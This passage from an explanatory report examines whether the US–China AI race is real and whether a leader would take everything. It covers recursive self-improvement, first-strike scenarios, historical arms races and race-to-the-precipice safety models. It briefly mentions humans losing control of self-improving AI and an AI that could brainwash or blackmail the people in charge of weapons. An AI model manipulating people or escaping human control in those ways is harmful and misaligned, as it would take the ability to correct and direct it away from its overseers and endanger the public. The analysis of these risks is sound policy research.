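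The table shows what some of the promoters stood to gain. Its examples come from Transformer and from International Business Times' *Trump's Call For AI Deregulation Gets Strong Backing From Big Tech*, which covers the companies' requests to the White House in early 2025.

| Who | Argument about China | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | China spends three times as much on AI, and the country that adopts new technology fastest wins wars | More military spending on AI; a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
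| Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm | A Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI | America loses if its developers cannot train on copyrighted material | Access to that material, and fewer rules |
| Meta | Open models are essential for beating China | Support for open models such as its own Llama |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Freedom to export more chips |

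Anthropic used the same rivalry to argue for tighter export controls, which Nvidia opposes. If people can use the race to argue both for and against tighter controls, even a government that is sure it is in a race still has to work out what would help it win.

The details in Transformer's article suggest that Silicon Valley played a smaller part in persuading Washington that it was in an AI race with China than the headline implies. The Chinese plan was real, and officials had their own reasons to worry about it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," says Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America. Her remark suggests that companies were using an argument that already worked.

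### Can talk of a race be dangerous in itself?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is risky even if nobody is racing. If people think of AI as a contest that one side must win, they have less patience for slow discussions about how to make it safe and who should benefit, and they are less willing to work with the other side. The rhetoric can also start a real race, because each government hears what the other is saying and prepares for the worst. A real race would bring further dangers, such as neglected safety work and a higher risk of conflict.

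The argument for AI dominance works like a security dilemma, in that each country's rhetoric weakens the case for caution in the other. Samm Sacks was attending the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. American opponents of regulation similarly cite China's ambitions to argue against safety advocates in the United States.

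ÓhÉigeartaigh now goes further and calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He co-wrote the paper on which Transformer based its article, so the article does not independently support his view.

The danger of the rhetoric depends on how much governments care about each other's words. One conversation in Shanghai is weak evidence that they do, and chip exports, military budgets and new data centres probably matter more to Beijing than the opening of a policy paper. Gentler language would not make a real rival disappear either. But leaders would lose almost nothing by not exaggerating. Trump, for example, could support every policy in the Action Plan without claiming that there is no second place.

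### Can an interested party be right?

Companies profit from the claim that there is an AI race. The claim may still be true, but their profit is a reason to check it with people who don't share their interest. In July 2025 The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. However, one source it quoted was from Wedbush Securities, a financial firm, and so was not disinterested.

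People who want to slow AI development also have interests at stake. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he sought rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. Sacks added that AI companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump said that the regulation these executives wanted would bankrupt them, and took this as a sign that their warnings were a hoax. His claim is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the rules would protect the companies. If Trump is right that the rules would bankrupt them, the executives are arguing against their own interest, which normally makes a warning more believable.

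Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain, so it makes more sense to check claims one at a time. Companies that said in 2025 that China was ahead in open models were asking for favours, but Caleb Withers of CNAS also judged that Chinese open models were beating American ones in both capability and use. Altman's claim about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" had no such support.

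## Would the leader in AI take everything?

Trump did not explain why the country that comes first in AI would take everything, but others have tried. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world. No developer has come close, because rivals have usually matched the best model within months. But people have done most of the research so far, and a lead could become much more valuable if AI systems took over that work.

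A lead could turn into dominance in three ways. AI could speed up the leader's own research, give the leader a weapon that disarms its rivals, or let one company take over the market.

### How a small lead could grow

Bostrom thought that the answer depended largely on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. If the transition took decades, other projects would have time to catch up, but if it took only days, a project with a lead of just a few months would probably complete it before the next one had begun.

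Leopold Aschenbrenner described in *Situational Awareness* how this might happen. He thought AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that a developer might then run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. They could make ten years' progress in algorithms in a year or less, so a lead of months could matter as much as a lead of years does now.

The table below shows what happens to a six-month lead in three imaginary cases. Both developers normally gain one point a month on a scale of AI ability. That is slightly slower than the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index, reports that the best score rose from 150 to 161 between August 2025 and April 2026.

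In the middle case, a developer's AI triples the pace of its research once it reaches 100 points. In the last case, the pace triples again at 118 points.

| | Steady progress | Pace triples once | Pace triples twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Leader 100, follower 94 | Leader 100, follower 94 | Leader 100, follower 94 |
| **After 6 months** | Leader 106, follower 100 | Leader 118, follower 100 | Leader 118, follower 100 |
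| **After 12 months** | Leader 112, follower 106 | Leader 136, follower 118 | Leader 172, follower 118 |
| **Gap after 12 months** | 6 points | 18 points | 54 points |

The follower stays six months behind in every case, so the gap in ability equals what the leader has gained in the past six months, and it widens only while the leader's progress is speeding up. Eighteen points is a large difference on Epoch's index, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 15 months earlier.

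The gap can also shrink again. Suppose that in the middle case progress drops back to one point a month once a system reaches 136. After 18 months the leader would have 142 points and the follower 136, the same six-point gap as at the start. To gain lasting dominance, the leader would have to use its advantage before the gap shrank, for instance by sabotaging the follower or buying up the supply of chips.

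Copying helps the follower but may not close the gap. Even if the follower could copy each of the leader's systems after four months, the gap in the last case would still be 36 points at the end of the year.

### Can AI progress sustain itself?

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why even fully automated research might not cause one. Good ideas get harder to find, and research may run short of something clever machines cannot supply, such as chips. They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding people and computing power.

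Their calculation traces how one improvement in algorithms could lead to another. Suppose a developer makes its algorithms 1 percent more efficient, so that it needs about 1 percent less computing power to train an equally good model. With the same computing power, its next model will score about 0.065 points more on Epoch's index. If each extra point made research 15 percent more productive, the better model would make it about 1 percent more productive. In the past, algorithms have improved roughly in proportion to research effort, so this would eventually make them another 1 percent more efficient. Each improvement would then lead to another of the same size. If each point raised research productivity by more than 15 percent, progress would accelerate by itself.

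Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has recently been about 9 percent. In that case, the first 1 percent leads to roughly another 0.6 percent, then 0.3 percent, and the effect dies away.

The evidence for that estimate is thin. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. The economists spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a time when AI had no clear effect on productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8. The gain would have had to be about tenfold to reach the threshold. The economists also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold.

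However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The latest few points could help researchers much more than the first few did.

Several things could still stop an acceleration after it had begun:

- **Chips and electricity.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some better algorithms only pay off in very large models. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
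- **Easy gains that run out.** Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and note that many observers see such agents picking only the low-hanging fruit. A piece of software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as good.
- **Narrow progress.** AI may improve fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A new drug or weapon needs physical tests, which take time however clever its designer is.

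A country with superhuman AI programmers but ordinary factories might find it hard to turn its lead into military or economic power.

Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed an earlier version of the paper in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. They called that version's estimates "very loose" and said they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

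A figure below 15 percent makes a permanent advantage less likely, but it doesn't refute the winner-takes-all claim. Even a temporary acceleration could give the leader a big advantage for a while, as the imaginary cases show. The leader might also regret its success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI.

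### How long have leads lasted?

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days. No later model has led for 100 days, although OpenAI's o1 led for 98. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, and Epoch found that they typically kept it for about seven weeks.

Companies have kept the lead longer than their individual models have. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point more. Judging by Epoch's scores, OpenAI led with one model after another from June 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November. OpenAI regained first place three weeks later and still held it in June 2026. By then, its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

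Chinese developers have been further behind. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones fairly quickly. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, and the average gap at eight points. The lag may be longer, because eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, the highest-scoring open-weight model in June 2026, still scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro had seven months earlier. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, and mentions some evidence of this among open-weight models.

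Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. Testers then had the models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. AISI concluded that open-weight models were now four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

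However, AISI did not predict that the gap would stay this small. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had recently shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and it did not know whether open-weight developers could match them. The Decoder reported that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, later beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It suggested that distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, might explain the result. Distillation works poorly for skills that the better model refuses to demonstrate.

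These leads all date from a period when progress was fairly steady and followers could study the leaders' products, so they cannot show what would happen if AI began rapidly improving itself. A developer with such an AI could keep its best systems secret. Rivals could then copy those systems only by stealing them, and Epoch could not measure them.

### Could the leader disarm its rivals?

Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence, with sensors that could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones that could sabotage missiles.

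The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons at once, without having rehearsed the attack under real conditions. If it missed a few, it could lose several cities. Even a very intelligent machine could not solve this problem by calculation, because it would lack much of the information it needed.

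The defender would also have time to respond, and many of its options do not need advanced AI. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or move its weapons at random. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs past border guards.

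He admits that he is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. But he thinks that if AI could do anything, racing to get it first would make little sense, since people could not safely trust even their own government with it.

Fearon makes a good case that being first would not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. But a leader in AI might still be able to bully or invade the many countries that have no nuclear weapons, and war between nuclear powers would still be a danger. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, notes that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to build a weapon that could disarm it might attack first.

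### Do military first movers keep their advantage?

AI could also bring smaller military advantages, such as faster analysis of drone video or better-coordinated attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how long these advantages might last. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, because it can improve many different weapons but is not a weapon itself.

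Horowitz argues that armed forces gain more from using an invention well than from having it first. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but mainly wanted planes that could spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield and attack on its own. A country could similarly develop the best AI and then waste it because its generals do not want to reorganise their forces.

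In his theory, first movers keep their advantage longest when a technology is expensive and has only military uses, as with stealth aircraft. Commercial technology spreads faster. Railways helped armies move quickly in the 19th century, but businesses wanted them too, so dense networks soon spread around the world and no country could stay ahead for long.

AI has some features of both. Training an advanced system takes a lot of expensive hardware, which keeps most countries out. But the trained system is software, which others can copy or steal and run much more cheaply. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects the commercial side to matter more and limit first-mover advantages in most uses of AI. His 2018 article dealt only with AI for specific tasks, so it is less informative about systems that could plan a military reorganisation themselves.

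### Would one company take the market?

A company with the best AI can attract more customers and investors, then spend the money on chips, data and staff to build an even better model. Training a model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs relatively little, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost across them. It may also learn from how they use its product. If these advantages are strong enough, the market "tips" and one company ends up with nearly all of it.

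The leader in AI would take everything only if rivals ran out of money and customers rejected cheaper models. Neither has happened yet. AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a company in second place can keep buying chips as long as investors believe in it. Cheaper models are also getting better. By AISI's estimate, one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but many customers would accept a somewhat worse model at a small fraction of the price.

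oiip, an Austrian foreign-policy institute, expects more concentration. It describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and points to near monopolies at every layer of the industry. But a near monopoly in chips does not give one AI developer the whole market, because the chip maker can earn money by selling to all of them. The danger would be greater if chips became so scarce that the richest developer could buy most of the supply.

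Even a company that won the market might not keep most of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The results suggest that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them.

### Does inventing AI matter more than using it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, which usually takes decades. He thinks this matters more than being first or dominating a new industry.

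Ding's main example is the late 19th century, when Germany led the world in the new chemical industry but the United States became the leading economic power. He credits this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips. But the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy, and Japan never caught up.

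If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead in building the best model will matter very little over 30 years. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* similarly predicts that advanced models will become widely available and that the advantage will go to whoever uses them best. Putin's revised view of AI leadership and China's AI Plus policy fit this argument.

AI seems to be spreading slowly so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent in the next three.

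Ding's examples are technologies that spread slowly, in large part because countries had to train engineers to redesign factories. An AI that could do the engineers' work might spread much faster, and the country with the best AI might then also be the quickest to use it. That country would still need chips, electricity and new equipment, and a rival with more of these could make better use of a slightly older model.

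## What do earlier arms races show?

In the past, governments have hurried to build weapons because they feared a rival was ahead. Historians can now check those fears against both sides' records, which nobody can yet do for AI. Four cases are especially well documented: the naval race between Britain and Germany, the building of the atomic bomb, the years when only America had one, and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

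### Britain and Germany at sea

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted two German battleships for every three British ones. He thought this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and so put pressure on Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

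In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so fast and heavily armed that it made older battleships look obsolete. The new design gave Britain only a brief advantage, because Germany added such ships to its own programme the same year and much of Britain's existing lead was in older battleships.

The race caused a public panic in 1909, when the Admiralty heard that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of its published timetable. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the British had expected to have 18 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13 by the spring of 1912, but now feared that Germany would have 17, or even 21. The previous year's budget had paid for two new British ships. The public now demanded eight, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually agreed.

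The reports were partly true. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two shipyards their contracts months early, saying he did it to get a better price. But neither ship entered service early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to finish a large warship, while the head of British naval intelligence thought they could do it in little more than two years. British visitors had seen the excellent factories of Krupp, the German arms manufacturer, but did not realise that its armour plate usually arrived late.

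One of the Admiralty's informants, H. H. Mulliner, managed a British arms company that would profit from new orders. The Admiralty knew this and asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". It received plenty, including from its own man in Berlin, so Seligmann does not think the admirals invented the threat. The admirals had good evidence that Germany had started building early, but they wrongly concluded that it would also finish early.

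Britain stayed ahead of Germany in the naval race, with 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction in 1914 to Germany's 26. Britain paid for its ships with new taxes that caused a constitutional crisis, while the German government struggled to raise the money. Bönker thinks Germany had lost almost as soon as the race started, but its naval leaders could not bring themselves to admit this before the war.

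Historians still argue about how much the Anglo-German naval race mattered. Some think British naval policy had more to do with protecting a worldwide empire than with Germany. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016) defends the older view that each navy feared the other and built against it.

### Racing against a German atomic bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and some of the world's best physicists stayed in Germany under the Nazis. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead in developing a nuclear weapon. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason physicists such as Leo Szilard urged the United States to build its own, which it did in the Manhattan Project.

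In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). German experts thought that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials for other things. The Germans also did not know they were behind. Time magazine reported that Samuel Goudsmit, who led an Allied mission to investigate their work, told the Senate that they had thought the Allies were even further from success.

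According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994), British scientists had learnt by the summer of 1943 that no German bomb was coming, but the Americans did not accept this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in early 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he would not rely on that conclusion while any doubt remained. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, Goudsmit's team removed the doubt when it found German research papers in Strasbourg.

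The project continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left before Christmas because he had worked on the bomb only to deter Hitler, but very few of his colleagues seem to have considered stopping.

By then the American government had other reasons to continue. It was still at war with Japan, and IEER's *Always the Target* reports that officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943. Some officials also saw the Soviet Union as the next rival. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

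The United States built the atomic bomb first and so could use it against Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Historians disagree about how much the bombings helped to end the war. Belfield and Ruhl put the Manhattan Project's spending at 0.4 percent of America's GDP in 1944. They think the project did more harm by bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner, since Soviet spies could steal American secrets and help the Soviet Union build a bomb more quickly.

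They also think the scientists, given how little they knew, were right to call for the project in 1942. By late 1944, a delay could no longer have let Germany win, so the case for continuing at full speed had to rest on the war with Japan or the coming rivalry with Stalin.

### Four years of American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No state in modern times has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage, yet the monopoly gave the Americans little control over the Soviet Union. Stalin helped communists take power across eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

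The monopoly had several weaknesses. For most of the period the United States had only a small number of bombs, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by invading western Europe. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over, say, a rigged election in Poland would also have been hard to believe. President Truman responded to the Berlin blockade by flying in food and coal.

The bomb may still have deterred Stalin from attacking western Europe, but this is hard to know because he may never have intended to attack. We also cannot conclude that every monopoly would be as weak as the American one. Another government might have used the bomb more ruthlessly, and a leader in AI whose systems could also prevent retaliation would have far more power than Truman did.

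The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, writes that American experts had agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. American intelligence had judged the German programme correctly in 1944, but its estimate for the Soviet Union was almost four years too late.

### The missile gap

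In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground.

The table gives American estimates of the Soviet force and what analysts later found. The figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970); *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by two former CIA analysts, Bird and Bird; and two State Department intelligence estimates, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

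| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate, 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Later finding | 4 launchers at one site, not counting the test range |

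In September 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, so the missile gap was in America's favour. Bird and Bird think America had probably been ahead since 1959.

In about 1958, Soviet leaders decided to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to concentrate on a better model. Nikita Khrushchev hid this by boasting in 1959 that the missiles were in mass production. American analysts could not photograph most of the country, and they reasoned correctly that a lack of firm evidence for missile bases did not mean there were none. But they then had to guess what the Soviets could build and would want to have.

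The guesses also followed the interests of the people making them. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, and it gave the highest figures. But even the Army and Navy overestimated the force by a factor of about 12, so bias explains only part of the error. Spy satellites, which sent back their first usable pictures in August 1960, eventually settled the question. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the West that Khrushchev was bluffing.

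The Soviet Union gained prestige from testing an ICBM first, but the United States deployed the first working unit, in 1959. After Sputnik, the American government responded to Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

The build-up continued after the gap turned out to be imaginary. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, exclaimed, "What an insane road we are both following," according to the National Security Archive (2021). His "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), later that year, listed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He said 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, but he still defended planning for the "worst plausible case".

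### Is the fear of falling behind usually mistaken?

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to warn against new claims of arms races, including one in AI. They say that "the best and the brightest" of two generations raced when they did not need to, and later regretted it. They want governments to gather more intelligence and assess it soberly before deciding to race.

They expect mistakes to be especially likely with AI, because software is harder to verify than missiles. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings's point that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on imitating something that doesn't exist. Sam Altman's unsupported claim in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" shows that misleading claims about a country's progress can also come from outside that country.

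One objection is that Belfield and Ruhl chose two famous mistakes. Other fears were justified. The Soviets did build an atomic bomb, and sooner than expected. The September 1961 estimate that lowered the count of Soviet ICBMs also confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within range of Europe. And the Soviets eventually built a large ICBM force. In 1963, American analysts expected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969. By October 1972 there were 1,527, according to an estimate published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

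The naval race is an even better counterexample. Tirpitz built his fleet to put pressure on Britain, and the British were right to worry about it even though they misjudged the speed of German shipyards. He wanted two German ships for every three British ones. With 26 German dreadnoughts, he would have had that ratio if Britain had built 39 instead of 45. The eight British ships of 1909 were a response to a mistaken estimate, but they helped Britain keep a safe lead.

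The Admiralty also had a sensible reason to assume the worst. A battleship took about three years to build, so if Britain had waited to see whether the German ships were early, it could not have caught up in time. Wasting money on an unnecessary ship was better than risking defeat in a war for lack of one. But the other side can reason in the same way, and then both build more than either needs.

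These cases can't show how often such fears are wrong, because they are too few and historians remember them for too many different reasons. They do show that governments have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated their rivals. Better intelligence corrected those errors but did not reliably slow the race. Groves had proof in November 1944 that there was no German bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. McNamara was still deploying missiles years after satellites had shown that the missile gap did not exist. By then, each project served new purposes, and many people's work depended on it.

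### Do arms races cause war?

Political scientists have two main explanations of how arms races relate to war, and they lead to opposite advice. In the *spiral model*, a security dilemma makes both sides more suspicious, which makes war more likely. Restraint and reassurance can then prevent a war that nobody wants. In the *deterrence model*, one side is aggressive and attacks when its opponent looks weak, so arming in response keeps the peace and restraint is dangerous.

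These models are hard to test against each other because both predict that rivals will often arm before a war. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. But Wallace counted each pair of countries in a world war separately, so a few big wars supplied many of his cases. Paul Diehl reanalysed the data in 1983 with different rules and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that ten of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

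Researchers have also questioned whether rivals respond to each other as closely as the spiral model assumes. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that America had not driven the nuclear arms race, according to *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* by Trachtenberg (2020), a former Pentagon official. The paper also cites Colin Gray's view that each country's own circumstances fuel its arms programme. If Wohlstetter and Gray are right, restraint by one side would affect the other less than supporters of a pause might hope.

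The naval race fits parts of both models. Germany wanted to change the balance of power, as the deterrence model assumes, but many Germans also sincerely feared a surprise attack by the Royal Navy. Bönker concludes that the race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914. But it left the two countries more hostile, and losing it fed German leaders' panic about their place in the world, which made them more willing to take risks that July. By this account, a race can be dangerous even after one side has clearly won.

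The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races have wasted money and made war more likely, but that a country which only wants security may be right to build up its forces in some situations. Two such situations are when attacking is easier than defending, and when a new technology makes the leading power's existing weapons obsolete, as the dreadnought did. People who expect superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence believe AI will create both situations at once, while people who expect gradual progress have much less reason to think so.

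### How AI differs from warships and bombs

Private companies built many of the dreadnoughts too, but governments decided how many to order. AI developers sell to millions of customers and decide for themselves how fast to develop the technology. To slow AI down, a government would have to restrain its companies, which is harder than cancelling an order for a ship. Companies in the same country may also race each other even when no foreign rival is close.

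AI has peacetime uses too, so a long delay could postpone new drugs and cheaper services, whereas building fewer battleships does not make medical care worse. Military preparations are also harder to recognise in a data centre than at a missile base.

Rivals can copy AI quickly. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even with the help of spies, while Chinese developers have recently trailed American ones by about seven months. Unless AI research starts to accelerate itself, a monopoly on a particular AI capability would probably be much shorter than the American monopoly on the bomb. Rivals can also test any model that a company sells, which gives them better information than the CIA had in 1957, though not about systems that a developer keeps to itself.

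The most important difference is that the winner of an AI race could lose control of what it has built. A dreadnought was dangerous mainly to the enemy, so a cautious British planner could assume the worst about Germany and order more ships. A cautious AI developer has to consider that its rival may be ahead, which is a reason to hurry, but also that its own system may be unsafe, which is a reason to wait. If the developer overestimates its rival, as the Admiralty did in 1909, it may skip the tests that would have revealed a problem with its own system.

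## Why would competition make developers less careful?

A developer that hurries to beat a rival makes an accident with its own system more likely. Several researchers have built mathematical models of when the fear of losing outweighs the fear of an accident. These models show which beliefs would make carelessness rational, but they are not evidence of how companies behave.

### Racing to the precipice

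Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. At a level of 0.4, the AI works as intended 40 percent of the time and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 minus its *enmity* if a rival builds one, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. An enmity of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, while an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

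Suppose team A has a skill of 1.7, team B 1.3 and team C 0.4. They all know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 1.0. B would then choose a safety level just below 0.3 and win, because a nearly 30 percent chance of success is better for B than losing, which is worth nothing. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the gap in skill between the two teams. B could now match A's score only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. C is too far behind to affect the result, so A wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

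This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in skill divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, A could choose a safety level of 0.8. B would need to go below 0.4 to win, but it values a 40 percent chance of its own success no more than an 80 percent chance of A's. The risk of disaster would be only 20 percent.

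The next table shows the average risk of disaster for different numbers of teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Enmity is set to 1, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 53% | 67% |

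Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's skill is public, the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in skill than two teams racing alone, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. When no team knows any team's skill, even its own, a team in a larger group is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

As an exception, having more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill. Only the weaker teams then take big risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If enmity is 0.5 and skills range from 0 to 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

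### Can it be dangerous to know where a rival stands?

The safest row of the table is the one where teams know nothing. A team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut safety to stay ahead, but a team that knows nothing may well be far ahead already, so cutting safety would be an unnecessary risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers are probably nearer to the bottom row, because they can test each other's products and see from public rankings that the best models often perform similarly.

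However, if enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, teams are safer when they know everyone's skill than when they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

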